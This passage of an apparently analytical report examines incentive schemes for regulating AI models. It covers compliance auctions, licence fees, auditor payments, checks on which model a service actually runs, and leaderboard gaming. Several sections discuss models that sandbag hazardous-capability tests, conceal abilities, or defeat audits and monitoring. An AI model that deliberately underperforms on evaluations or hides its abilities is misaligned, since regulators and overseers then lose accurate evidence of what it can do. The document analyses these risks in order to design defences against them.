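*β*(*v*) = 4 + *v*²/4.

| Value of the reward to the developer | Spending above the minimum | Chance of winning | Expected gain from competing |
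|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $62,500 | 25% | $62,500 |
| $1 million | $250,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| $1.5 million | $562,500 | 75% | $562,500 |

Bornstein and colleagues prove the same for any distribution of values. If the minimum costs *p* and the values have density *f*, a developer that values the reward at *v* spends *p* plus the integral of *z* · *f*(*z*) from zero to *v*. Every developer that enters and places some value on the reward therefore submits more than the minimum. In the example, the average developer collects a reward worth $667,000 and spends an extra $333,000, or 50 cents of additional compliance spending per dollar of reward.

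The prize also attracts developers that would otherwise stay out. A developer that values release at only $3.9 million would lose $100,000 under a simple pass mark. If it also values the prize at $1 million, it expects to gain $150,000 by entering the auction.

To check their formulas, Bornstein and colleagues simulated 100,000 contests between two developers and varied one developer's spending by up to 50% in either direction. That developer always did best by spending the amount the formula gave. Compared with a simple pass mark, the auction raised participation by up to 15% and average spending by up to 20%. When total values are evenly distributed, their formula gives a spending increase of about 19% if meeting the minimum costs a quarter of the highest possible value, but only 10% if it costs three-quarters.

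The formulas behind these figures are not quite consistent, because they count every developer whose total value exceeds the cost of the minimum as a competitor, even if entering would lose it money. When the minimum costs half the highest possible value, about a fifth of those developers would lose money by entering, so the real competition would be somewhat different. The simulated developers are also programmed to follow the theory, so the results don't show how real companies would bid.

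### Small rewards and poor measurements

In the simulations, the extra reward makes up a quarter of a developer's total value on average. Bornstein and colleagues' examples include a $10,000 tax credit and a Google model whose release is worth $3 billion. No company would spend more than $10,000 extra to win a $10,000 credit. For the Google model, the reward would have to be worth $1 billion to make up a quarter of the total. An earlier release date might be worth that much to a large company, but few regulators could offer $1 billion in cash.

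The 20% is also an increase in spending, which may produce much less than a 20% improvement. Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of faces, varying the share of training data from a minority group. As that share rose from 5% to 50%, an unfairness score fell from 22.55 to 9.38, which supports their assumption that compliance costs money. But raising the share from 25% to 30%, a 20% increase in minority data, lowered the score only from 15.78 to 15.44. Raising it to 35% lowered the score to 13.09.

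Random measurement errors make the simple pass mark look better. Suppose each score has a typical error equal to the effect of $500,000 of spending. A developer with $10 million at stake would then spend about $1.02 million above the minimum to avoid failing through bad luck. Adding a reward worth $1 million to everyone would raise that to about $1.2 million. So part of the auction's advantage over a pass mark comes from assuming that the regulator measures compliance perfectly.

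Errors that a developer can exploit are more serious. If compliance means a low score on a test of hazardous capabilities, sandbagging may be the cheapest way to bid. A developer that spends $250,000 on making its model safer could lose to one that spends $10,000 on making its model fail the test. Combining several measurements doesn't solve this. Bornstein and colleagues suggest averaging expert ratings of safety benchmarks, resistance to attack, privacy, watermarking and plans for extreme risks, but a developer would spend its money on whichever of these raises the average most cheaply.

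When compliance is expensive to produce and hard to fake, the auction leads developers to submit more compliant models. They still don't build the most compliant models they could, because how much they spend depends on how much they value the reward. A developer that already has a safer version should submit it, unless that version would sell less well. Repeating the auction can also attract unfinished models. Bornstein and colleagues note that a developer partway through training has a reason to submit early, since it might win the reward and loses nothing if it doesn't.

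### Licences as bets

A licence fee can separate compliant from non-compliant providers before any testing. Suppose that, in the licensing scheme of Singh and colleagues, the fee is $1 million and the licence is worth $20 million if the model passes the test and nothing if it fails. A non-compliant provider with a 5% chance of passing expects to receive 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million, which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to buy the licence. A compliant provider with an 80% chance expects $16 million, or $15 million after the fee, so it buys the licence.

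More generally, if the fee is *C* and the most a licence can be worth is *R*, a provider can expect to profit only if its chance of passing exceeds *C*/*R*. A test's false-positive rate is the rate at which it passes providers that should fail. Singh and colleagues show that the regulator can turn a test into a licence by setting *C*/*R* equal to that rate, as long as compliant providers pass more often. Stephen Bates and co-authors drew a similar connection in 2022 for the case with only one way to be non-compliant.

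The fee also removes the benefit of applying repeatedly. A provider with a 5% chance of passing would need 20 attempts on average, costing $20 million in total, to get a licence worth $20 million. But the regulator has to control what the licence is worth. Singh and colleagues treat that value as a limit on the price a provider may charge. If the regulator sets no limit and a pass is worth $1 billion, the non-compliant provider can expect to gain $50 million, before the fee, from each $1 million application. The regulator would then have to raise the fee to $50 million or use a test that passes only one non-compliant model in a thousand.

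A provider must also know its own chances of success. If it believes they are 80% when they are really 5%, it will buy the licence.

The licence gives a provider some reason to submit a better version. Raising the chance of passing from 80% to 95% is worth $3 million, so the provider will do it if it costs less than that. It has no reason to improve a model that is already certain to pass. The licence mainly encourages providers to decide honestly whether to enter, and even that depends on the model behaving the same way in the test and in use. A provider whose model can hide a hazardous ability will still pay the fee, and the $20 million the licence is worth gives it another reason not to disclose the ability.

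### Why a checklist can prevent perfect sorting

Singh and colleagues prove that licences can admit every compliant provider and keep out all the others only if every mixture of non-compliant results also counts as non-compliant.

The expected value of a licence under a mixture of models is the average of its expected values under each model. If a provider can't expect to earn back the fee with either model A or model B, a provider whose results are a mixture of theirs can't either. Licences that keep out A and B therefore keep out every mixture of the two, and wrongly exclude any mixture that complies with the rules.

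The proof in the other direction shows how to build the licences. If every mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant, then for any compliant provider, some way of scoring the evidence gives it a higher average score than any non-compliant provider. The regulator rescales this score so that the best non-compliant provider expects to earn exactly the fee, and the compliant provider expects to earn more.

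A checklist can violate the condition, for example one that requires a model to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests about hacking and at least 80% of those about biological weapons.

| | Hacking requests refused | Biological requests refused | Meets both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 65% | No |
| Model B | 65% | 100% | No |
| A or B, chosen at random for each request | 82.5% | 82.5% | Yes |

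The provider in the last row has built two failing models and improved neither. The regulator can't distinguish its answers from those of a provider with one model that refuses 82.5% of each kind, so the regulator has to admit both providers or exclude both.

This is less of a problem if the regulator only cares how the service behaves. With a long enough test, the regulator can check each requirement separately, exclude A and B almost every time, and admit any service that really refuses 82.5% of both kinds. The theorem still holds, because the evidence is now a whole test, and a failing provider would not benefit from choosing A or B once for the entire test. The checklist remains a problem if a licence depends on a single answer, or if the regulator wants to exclude providers that combine failing models.

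Singh and colleagues suggest two remedies. The regulator can treat all mixtures of failing models as failing, but this also excludes the honest provider at 82.5%. Or it can replace the checklist with an average, such as requiring a model to refuse more than 85% of requests overall. This threshold excludes A, B and every mixture of them, but admits a model that refuses all hacking requests and only 75% of biological ones.

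### Letting the licence grow during the test

A regulator can also let a licence gain or lose value with each test result. Suppose a model must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests. The licence is initially worth the $1 million fee, and the provider chooses a stake *λ*. Each refusal multiplies the licence's value by 1 + 0.3*λ*, up to a limit of $20 million, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 1 − 0.7*λ*. For a model that refuses exactly 70% of requests, the average multiplier is 1 whatever the stake, so a provider whose model refuses 70% or less can't expect to make money.

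To make its licence grow as fast as possible over a long test, a provider should choose a stake of about 0.95 if it expects to refuse 90% of requests, and about 0.24 if it expects to refuse 75%. The stake is therefore evidence of how good the provider thinks its model is. At those stakes, the licence typically reaches $20 million after about 26 requests for the better model and about 490 for the other, so a provider that only just complies needs a much longer test to benefit.

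Singh and colleagues tested these ideas in three small experiments. In the first, a provider mixed three prohibited distributions of results in equal parts. A regulator that separately compared the evidence with each of the three distributions granted a licence, but one that also prohibited their mixtures did not.

The second experiment used classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by looking at the background. The fee was 15 and the maximum value of a licence was 250. The first 300 samples were used to set up the comparison. After that, the licence of a classifier trained to rely less on the background grew to the maximum, while the licence of an ordinary classifier never recovered the fee. Most of the difference came from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

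The third experiment simulated providers whose models favoured one group over another. The limit on the gap between the groups was 0.6, but the regulator's statistic overstated the gap, so the scheme was stricter than intended. Singh and colleagues report that a provider with a gap of 0.5 may stay out, and that providers start to take part when the gap is down to about 0.45.

### Paying auditors to look harder

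Both schemes need good tests, and somebody has to be paid to develop them. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies how a government should reward private auditors when it can't tell which ones are careful. A careful auditor invests in better tools and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a cursory one saves one unit of cost but catches none.

The AI companies in the model are racing to release a new product. An unsafe company works faster but risks a disaster. Bova et al. focus on cases where each company is tempted to cut corners, although they would be collectively better off if all of them were safe. A company sees how careful its auditor is before it decides how to behave, so it can be safe with a careful auditor and unsafe with a cursory one.

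One option is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Another, which Bova et al. call a vigilant incentive, is to pay every auditor and take the money back if the government later finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives an auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Careful auditor, bounty | Cursory auditor, bounty | Careful auditor, vigilant | Cursory auditor, vigilant |
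|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. When an auditor becomes careful, the companies it audits become safe, so it catches nobody and earns nothing from the better tools it paid for. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor still never collects it. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful auditor keeps its payment for deterring unsafe behaviour, while a cursory one loses it.

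Bova et al. then simulate what happens when 50 auditors and 50 companies gradually copy whichever strategies earn more. With bounties, auditors stop investing and companies stay unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many, but not all, auditors become careful in the cases where it matters. Once companies are reliably safe, a cursory auditor earns more than a careful one (first row), so some auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return.

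They also consider several alternatives:

- Paying every auditor the same amount, with no conditions, changes nothing, because cursory work is still cheaper.
- Mixing the two incentives is risky. If bounties make up 20% of the payments, the market for careful auditing collapses, while at 10% it survives but works slightly less well.
- Fining auditors after a disaster they should have prevented can eliminate cursory auditing except where risks are very low. But if careful auditors also expect large fines, they may leave the market.
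- Direct government inspection with the same 60% detection rate deters more unsafe behaviour, but also slows companies in cases where society would prefer them to take the risk.

Bova et al. prefer private auditors to direct inspection because auditors stop investing where they can't change companies' behaviour. However, they find that overregulation matters much less if an accident would mostly harm people outside the industry, which weakens this argument. The benefits of vigilant incentives also shrink with ten AI companies instead of 50, and few companies build the most advanced models.

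Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, have a good record. Bova et al. point out that companies offer the bounties themselves and usually face no punishment for what the outsiders find. If a regulator restricted companies because of the reports, bug bounties could fail in the same way as bounties for auditors.

### Will auditors use their best forecasting model?

The vigilant incentive depends on the government discovering what auditors miss. In the model, the government always takes back a cursory auditor's payment when the companies are unsafe. If it discovers only a fraction *d* of the misses, careful work is profitable only when the payment exceeds 1/*d* units. At *d* = 20%, the government must pay more than 5 units instead of 1. It may discover hidden abilities even less often, and in the worst case only through the disaster that the audit should have prevented.

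The same arithmetic applies to the security firm and its forecasting models. Suppose the regulator pays the firm in advance and takes the money back if it discovers that a forecast favoured the wrong answer. It discovers each such error with probability *d*. The strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the cheap one 40%, so using the strong one lowers the chance of losing the payment by 0.3*d*. The strong model costs $5 more, so the payment must exceed $16.67/*d* for the firm to use it. That threshold is $16.67 if the regulator discovers every error, the same as under the V-shaped scoring rule, and $83.33 if it discovers one in five.

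The regulator also has to penalize false alarms, or an auditor can keep every payment by declaring every model unsafe. Bova et al. warn that auditors may also fake or exaggerate findings to collect bounties. A proper scoring rule applied to a random sample of retested models penalizes both false alarms and failures to flag unsafe models.

A market scoring rule has a milder version of the problem with bounties. If careful auditing makes companies safe and everyone knows it, the market price for a dangerous result will start close to zero, and an accurate forecast will earn very little. With a starting price of 0.05 and *b* = $10, a firm whose strong model gives a probability of 0.01 expects to earn 25 cents. To keep such a firm investing in good models, the regulator has to pay it for maintaining the capacity to audit, even in years when there is nothing to find.

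## How can an auditor tell which model was actually run?

If a regulator could see which model an agent ran, it could reimburse the security firm's computing bill, or approve for sale exactly the model that passed the test. Both arrangements give agents a reason to substitute models. The firm may collect a fee for running its strong forecasting model but run a cheaper one. A developer may send the laboratory a stronger or specially tuned version of the model it sells to customers.

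### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the strong model costs $2 more per forecast than the cheap one, and the regulator pays a flat fee for forecasts from the strong one. The firm puts up a deposit *S*, which it forfeits if a check finds that it ran the wrong model. Let *a* be the chance that the regulator checks a forecast, *d* the chance that a check catches a cheap model, *f* the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest firm, and *g* the saving from cheating. An honest firm expects to lose *afS*. A cheating firm gains *g* and expects to lose *adS*. Honesty therefore pays when

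*a*(*d* − *f*)*S* > *g*.

If the regulator checks 5% of forecasts, with 80% detection and 2% false alarms, the deposit must exceed 2/(0.05 × 0.78), or about $51.

False alarms weaken the deterrent, because a firm that might be punished anyway has less to gain from being honest. They also make honest work less profitable. In the table, the other numbers stay the same.

| False alarms | Smallest deposit | Honest firm's expected loss per forecast |
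|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50.00 | $0.00 |
| 2% | $51.28 | $0.05 |
| 20% | $66.67 | $0.67 |
| 50% | $133.33 | $3.33 |

An honest firm that makes a profit of 50 cents a forecast would leave the market if a fifth of checks on honest work raised false alarms. Checking less often wouldn't keep it in the market, because the regulator would have to raise the deposit in proportion. At the smallest sufficient deposit, the honest firm's expected loss is *gf*/(*d* − *f*), where *g* is the saving from cheating, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *d* is the rate at which checks catch cheating.

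Paying for accuracy reduces the deposit needed. If the strong model costs $5 more than the cheap one and there is no reward for accuracy, the deposit has to exceed $128. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* = $10, a firm that switches to its cheap model saves $5 but gives up $3.48 in expected earnings. Its net saving is $1.52, so a deposit of about $39 is enough.

### Using unpaid earnings as the deposit

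A small auditor may not have the cash for a deposit. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes an Open Inference Market that avoids the need for most of the deposit. In this market, owners of idle graphics processors run AI models for strangers. A worker returns its result and signs a receipt. A random number published afterwards decides whether an auditor will replay the job, so the worker can't do honest work only on the jobs that will be checked. Random settlement of bets depends on the same uncertainty. The market holds each payment for *W* days, and a worker caught cheating forfeits everything it is still owed.

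A worker that does *λ* jobs a day at a price of *r* is usually owed *rλW*. Lin and Zhang assume, conservatively, that cheating on a job saves the whole price. If the market checks each job with probability *p*, cheating doesn't pay when *p* · *d* · *rλW* ≥ *r*, which simplifies to

*pλ* ≥ 1/(*dW*).

The number of replays needed per worker per day doesn't depend on how busy the worker is. With 90% detection and a seven-day wait, 0.16 replays a day are enough, or about 0.32 with a safety factor of two. At the higher rate, a worker with 200 jobs a day has one job in 630 checked, and a worker with 20,000 has one in 63,000 checked. New workers have little to forfeit, so they start with heavier checking and a cash bond of about a ninth of one payment.

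An auditing firm handles far fewer jobs than these workers. If it makes 400 forecasts a year, 0.32 replays a day would mean checking 29% of them. Delaying each payment to the firm by 90 days would reduce the number of checks to about nine a year once its unpaid earnings had built up. A regulator could reasonably impose that delay, since agents already wait for laboratory results before their bets pay.

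Lin and Zhang's deterrence condition leaves out false alarms. Including them replaces the detection rate *d* with *d* − *f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate, which changes little if the checks are good. Their separate result on honest workers is much more restrictive. If an honest worker will accept losing at most 1% of its income to false accusations, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 1% of the detection rate. With 90% detection, the limit is 0.9%, so at a 1% false-alarm rate no frequency of checking both deters cheats and keeps honest workers. A longer wait doesn't help, because it increases what cheats and honest workers both forfeit.

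The theory assumes that workers are risk-neutral and don't collude with auditors. There is very little evidence from practice. A small network called BeeNet already combines replays with a seven-day wait, and Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests. Sixteen of these had randomness switched off, and for those, each of the two models gave the same output every time. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that this is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

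### Which claims to check

When firms can claim to have run models of different quality, the regulator also has to divide its checks among the claims. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* studies this problem for benefit and credit fraud, and assumes that agents respond to audit rates by settling into the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. In the best policy, the auditor doesn't check claims below a threshold, and checks the others just often enough that lying about any of them is about equally unattractive.

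If claim *k* pays *m*ₖ, the fine for a false claim is *F*ₖ and the principal checks with probability *p*ₖ, a liar expects *m*ₖ − *p*ₖ*F*ₖ. Setting this equal to a common value *u* gives

*p*ₖ = (*m*ₖ − *u*)/*F*ₖ.

For example, the regulator might pay $1 for a forecast from a cheap model, $3 for one from a middling model and $7 for one from a strong model, and fine firms $20 if it catches them lying. A firm that owns only a cheap model earns $1 by being honest, so the regulator has to keep the expected payoff from lying just below $1. It does this by checking slightly more than 10% of middling claims, slightly more than 30% of strong claims and no cheap ones. If checks are expensive, the regulator may do better to tolerate some lies. Checking only about 20% of strong claims, and almost no others, keeps owners of middling models honest but lets owners of cheap models claim to have used a better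 one.

The regulator can publish these rates in advance. The paper proves that adjusting them after seeing the claims gains nothing, as long as fines don't rise proportionally faster than payments. A regulator that doesn't know how common each true type is can learn good rates over repeated rounds. Heavier fines and cheaper checks never leave the principal worse off.

That last result assumes that the checks never make mistakes. With a 2% false-alarm rate, an honest firm making strong claims would lose an average of 12 cents per forecast (0.3 × 0.02 × $20). Doubling the fine and halving the checks would leave that average unchanged, but a cautious firm would mind the rarer, larger fine more.

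### Comparing answers with a reference model

The least demanding real checks need only the text a service returns and a copy of the declared model on the auditor's own computers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the service's answers among many answers from the local copy. If the service runs the declared model, every rank is equally likely. The prompts have to look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognises a test can send it to the declared model and keep using a different one for everything else.

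Honest services also differ from one another. They may add hidden instructions, discourage repetition or choose a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates such differences:

1. The auditor collects one answer to each of, say, 200 prompts.
2. It uses its copy of the declared model to measure how surprising each answer is compared with a typical answer from that model, in standard deviations.
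3. It picks the temperature at which these scores sum as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift all the answers together.
4. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would usually produce under any of 16 to 19 permitted configurations. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

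Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 ordinary honest services running one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. They also simulated dishonest services that took one answer in ten from another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. After they recalibrated the rank-based test and another older method to tolerate the same honest variation, neither caught any of the main substitutes in the short-answer settings.

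At these prices, the regulator could check every batch. A service that replaces 20 of 200 answers saves $40 if each substitution saves $2. Even with the highest false-alarm rate and the lowest of those 13 detection rates, a deposit of about $65 per batch would deter the substitution. An honest service would lose about $4.50 a batch to false alarms on average, or roughly 2 cents an answer.

Some services had rates well above the averages. Of the 26 services, 23 stayed below the 0.9% limit from Lin and Zhang's example, but the developer of Qwen had a rate of 3.5% on its own service. A provider whose settings look suspicious could face repeated accusations. Audits flagged another service, which openly adds its own instructions, 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones.

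The test can also miss a substitute that is closely related to the declared model. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, taken from the developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of dishonest services on long answers, even when they replaced a quarter of the answers. When they replaced one answer in ten, it caught almost none, so *d* − *f* was about zero and no deposit would have worked. A developer's specially tuned variant may be just as hard to tell from the original.

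A forecast of "0.9" also provides almost no evidence for this kind of test. The regulator would have to ask for everything the forecasting model wrote while reaching its answer.

### Running the model again

If the agent cooperates, the auditor can rerun the declared model on the same input. An auditor who required an exact match would wrongly accuse many honest agents, because computers round numbers, so small changes in the order of calculation can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

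One method has the agent and the auditor share a seed, the number that fixes a computer's random choices. For each token in the agent's output, the auditor works out which token its own copy of the model would have chosen with that seed. If the two differ, the auditor measures how far the agent's token was from being chosen. More than 98% of tokens match when the agent is honest, and most of the others are near-ties. A different model, or a compressed version of the right one, produces larger and more frequent gaps.

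With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original with an AUC above 0.999. In other words, a sample from the compressed model would look more suspicious than an honest sample over 99.9% of the time. The AUC is not a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the auditor sets the threshold and which hardware it counts as normal. For one of two models tested on mixed hardware, Karvonen and colleagues had trouble separating a small change in temperature from honest variation.

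The agent needs no extra compute. The auditor has to run the model, but it can process a finished text in one pass, typically at three to five times the throughput of generating it. For open models, the auditor can avoid sharing a seed by sending requests with randomness switched off.

A faster version needs only two tokens of output and a compressed record of the model's internal state. But this record shows only that the internal state matches the text, not which model wrote it. The security firm could write a forecast with its cheap model, pass the text through its strong one and submit a valid record. Cryptographic proofs are harder to fake but far too slow. For a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of about 23 days to prepare and 18 days to produce the proof.

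All the methods that rerun or score text need a trusted copy of the declared model. A copy is easy to get if the firm uses an open model. If the strong model is the firm's own, the firm would have to give a copy to the regulator or to a third party it trusts, and it might declare a weaker model for fear of a leak.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the agent was dishonest. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that lowered the quality of answers for weeks before anyone noticed. An agent should be able to appeal before it loses its deposit, as it can in Lin and Zhang's market.

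### Submitting one model and releasing another

Public leaderboards show what developers do when a high score brings publicity. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters. The leaderboard's operator complained that Meta should have made this clearer, and promised to add the publicly released version (quoted in Willison, 2025).

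Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Developers could see the private scores and publish only the variant they preferred. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose two variants have the same true score *μ*, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average gap is 2*σ*/√π, so

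E[higher score] = *μ* + *σ*/√π ≈ *μ* + 0.56*σ*.

The best of ten such scores is 1.54*σ* too high on average, and the best of 27 is about 2*σ* too high.

Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Their margins of error imply a *σ* of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above average by luck. If the variants' true scores also varied with a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner's measured score would be about 31 points above average. Half of that would be luck, and half would be real improvement from picking a better variant.

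Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. Arena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger, because the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

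Arena estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. If the variants were equally good, that would imply a *σ* of about 5 points. Four times as many votes cut the error in half, so much of the disagreement is about how many votes a score rests on. New votes remove the luck, but the developer still benefits from having tested many variants on the leaderboard's own voters. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model, and says any developer may do it within the system's capacity.

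The rules have since become stricter about lucky scores and about whether the tested model is the one released. LMArena's September policy (2025) marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers models listed shortly before their full release. For these models, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If Arena finds that the two models differ, it removes the score until it can test the model again. However, developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh, Nan and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

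A laboratory that audits a model can keep a copy of the version it tested, as well as asking for a written promise. It can then compare the public service with that copy using the methods above, and repeat the comparison after release. A developer that sells a different model changes every answer, which should usually be easier to detect than changing one in ten.

In a test of hazardous ability, a developer can use the same selection to get a low score. Suppose restrictions apply to models that complete at least 8 of the 20 network exercises, and the audited model has an even chance of completing each one. It completes fewer than 8 about 13% of the time. If the developer can privately run the official test on five equally capable variants and submit the lowest score, that score falls below the limit 51% of the time. None of the variants has to underperform deliberately. The regulator can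 prevent this by counting only the first official run, or by retesting the chosen variant on new exercises, where it would again have a 13% chance of scoring below the limit.

### The model that nobody declared

Identity checks compare the model an agent ran with the one it declared. A firm that declares and runs its middling model will pass every check, even if it has a stronger model it isn't using. A developer will also pass if it submits a weakened model and sells that same model, even if it keeps a stronger one for its own use. Identity checks can't distinguish an honest agent from one that holds back a stronger model, so *d* equals *f* and no deposit can satisfy the deterrence condition.

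Checking which model was run can't detect sandbagging by the declared model either. If a developer trains a model to fail a hazardous test, an auditor who reruns the test will see the model fail again, with nearly every token matching the original run. If poor instructions or missing tools held the model back the first time, they will also hold it back in the rerun.

For the security firm, a reliable identity check still removes much of the problem. The regulator can offer a higher fee if the firm declares a strong model, which gives the firm a reason to declare it as long as the fee covers the running cost and the risk of exposure. A developer facing $50 million in restrictions would need a fee of roughly that size. To catch the developer concealing a model, the regulator would need evidence that the model exists, such as the training records that Abaluck wants outside forecasters to read.

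## How do such markets compare with testing models directly?

A regulator normally tests a model directly to find out what it can do, so a market is only worth running if it adds something to those tests or makes them cheaper.

### What direct testing involves

The cheapest direct test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. Experts can also probe a model by hand, which people in the field call red-teaming, and change their approach as they see how it responds. If they have the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they can examine its internal states or train a copy of it further. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, some testing firms also bring in doctors, hiring managers or insurance adjusters to judge whether a system would work reliably in their fields. (Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors.)

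An audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, based on access to non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, with auditors seeing more and relying less on trust at the higher levels.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What auditors can still miss |
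|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; all weights, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
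| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident computing records, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. Even level 1 was rare when they surveyed the field in December 2025. One of the first examples was a review by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most outside evaluators could only query a model as an ordinary customer would, and they tested it once instead of following later updates. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

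The higher levels would help auditors find undeclared models. A developer keeps many versions of its models, and an audit can correctly find that the public product is well controlled while missing a riskier version inside the company. At level 3, auditors would compare the developer's total computing with the training runs it has reported, which an outside trader can't do. A large gap would suggest an undisclosed model.

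### What the law requires and what developers have promised

As of early December 2026, American laws on the most advanced models mostly require disclosure. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies under California's SB 53 design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 or 24 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, according to Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further and requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. A compliance audit differs from a test of ability because a developer can follow all of its own procedures without knowing what its model can do.

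California has also begun to regulate auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register, and the state will also offer approved organisations an optional credential. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have financial interests that would impair their objectivity. The laws don't require developers to get an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability. An executive order later that month brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside the leading companies.

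Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Miranda Bogen of CDT, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, objects that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

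*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia have each voluntarily promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### Who chooses the auditor

Under most of these proposals, the developer selects and pays its own auditor. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* treats this as the central flaw, since an auditor with a reputation for strictness may lose clients. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounting frauds got past their auditors. They want auditors to be paid the same whatever they find, but admit that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect its findings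 to affect whether it gets future work. Financial auditing often treats a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. With so few leading AI developers, a specialist auditor would have trouble keeping each client below that share.

A scoring rule could offset the pressure, but it would be expensive. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a model will pass the hazardous test, and expects that saying so would cost it $300,000 in future work. To make the auditor report 0.9 instead of 0.1, the regulator would need a logarithmic rule with a *b* of about $171,000 on that one question. A market has the advantage that traders who don't work for the developer have no contract to lose, but they usually know less than an auditor with access to internal records.

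Betting creates a different conflict of interest for anyone who runs the tests. An auditor who has bet on "no" can profit by testing carelessly, so the people who settle the bets must not trade.

### How well do direct tests find hidden ability?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, provides the most direct evidence. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

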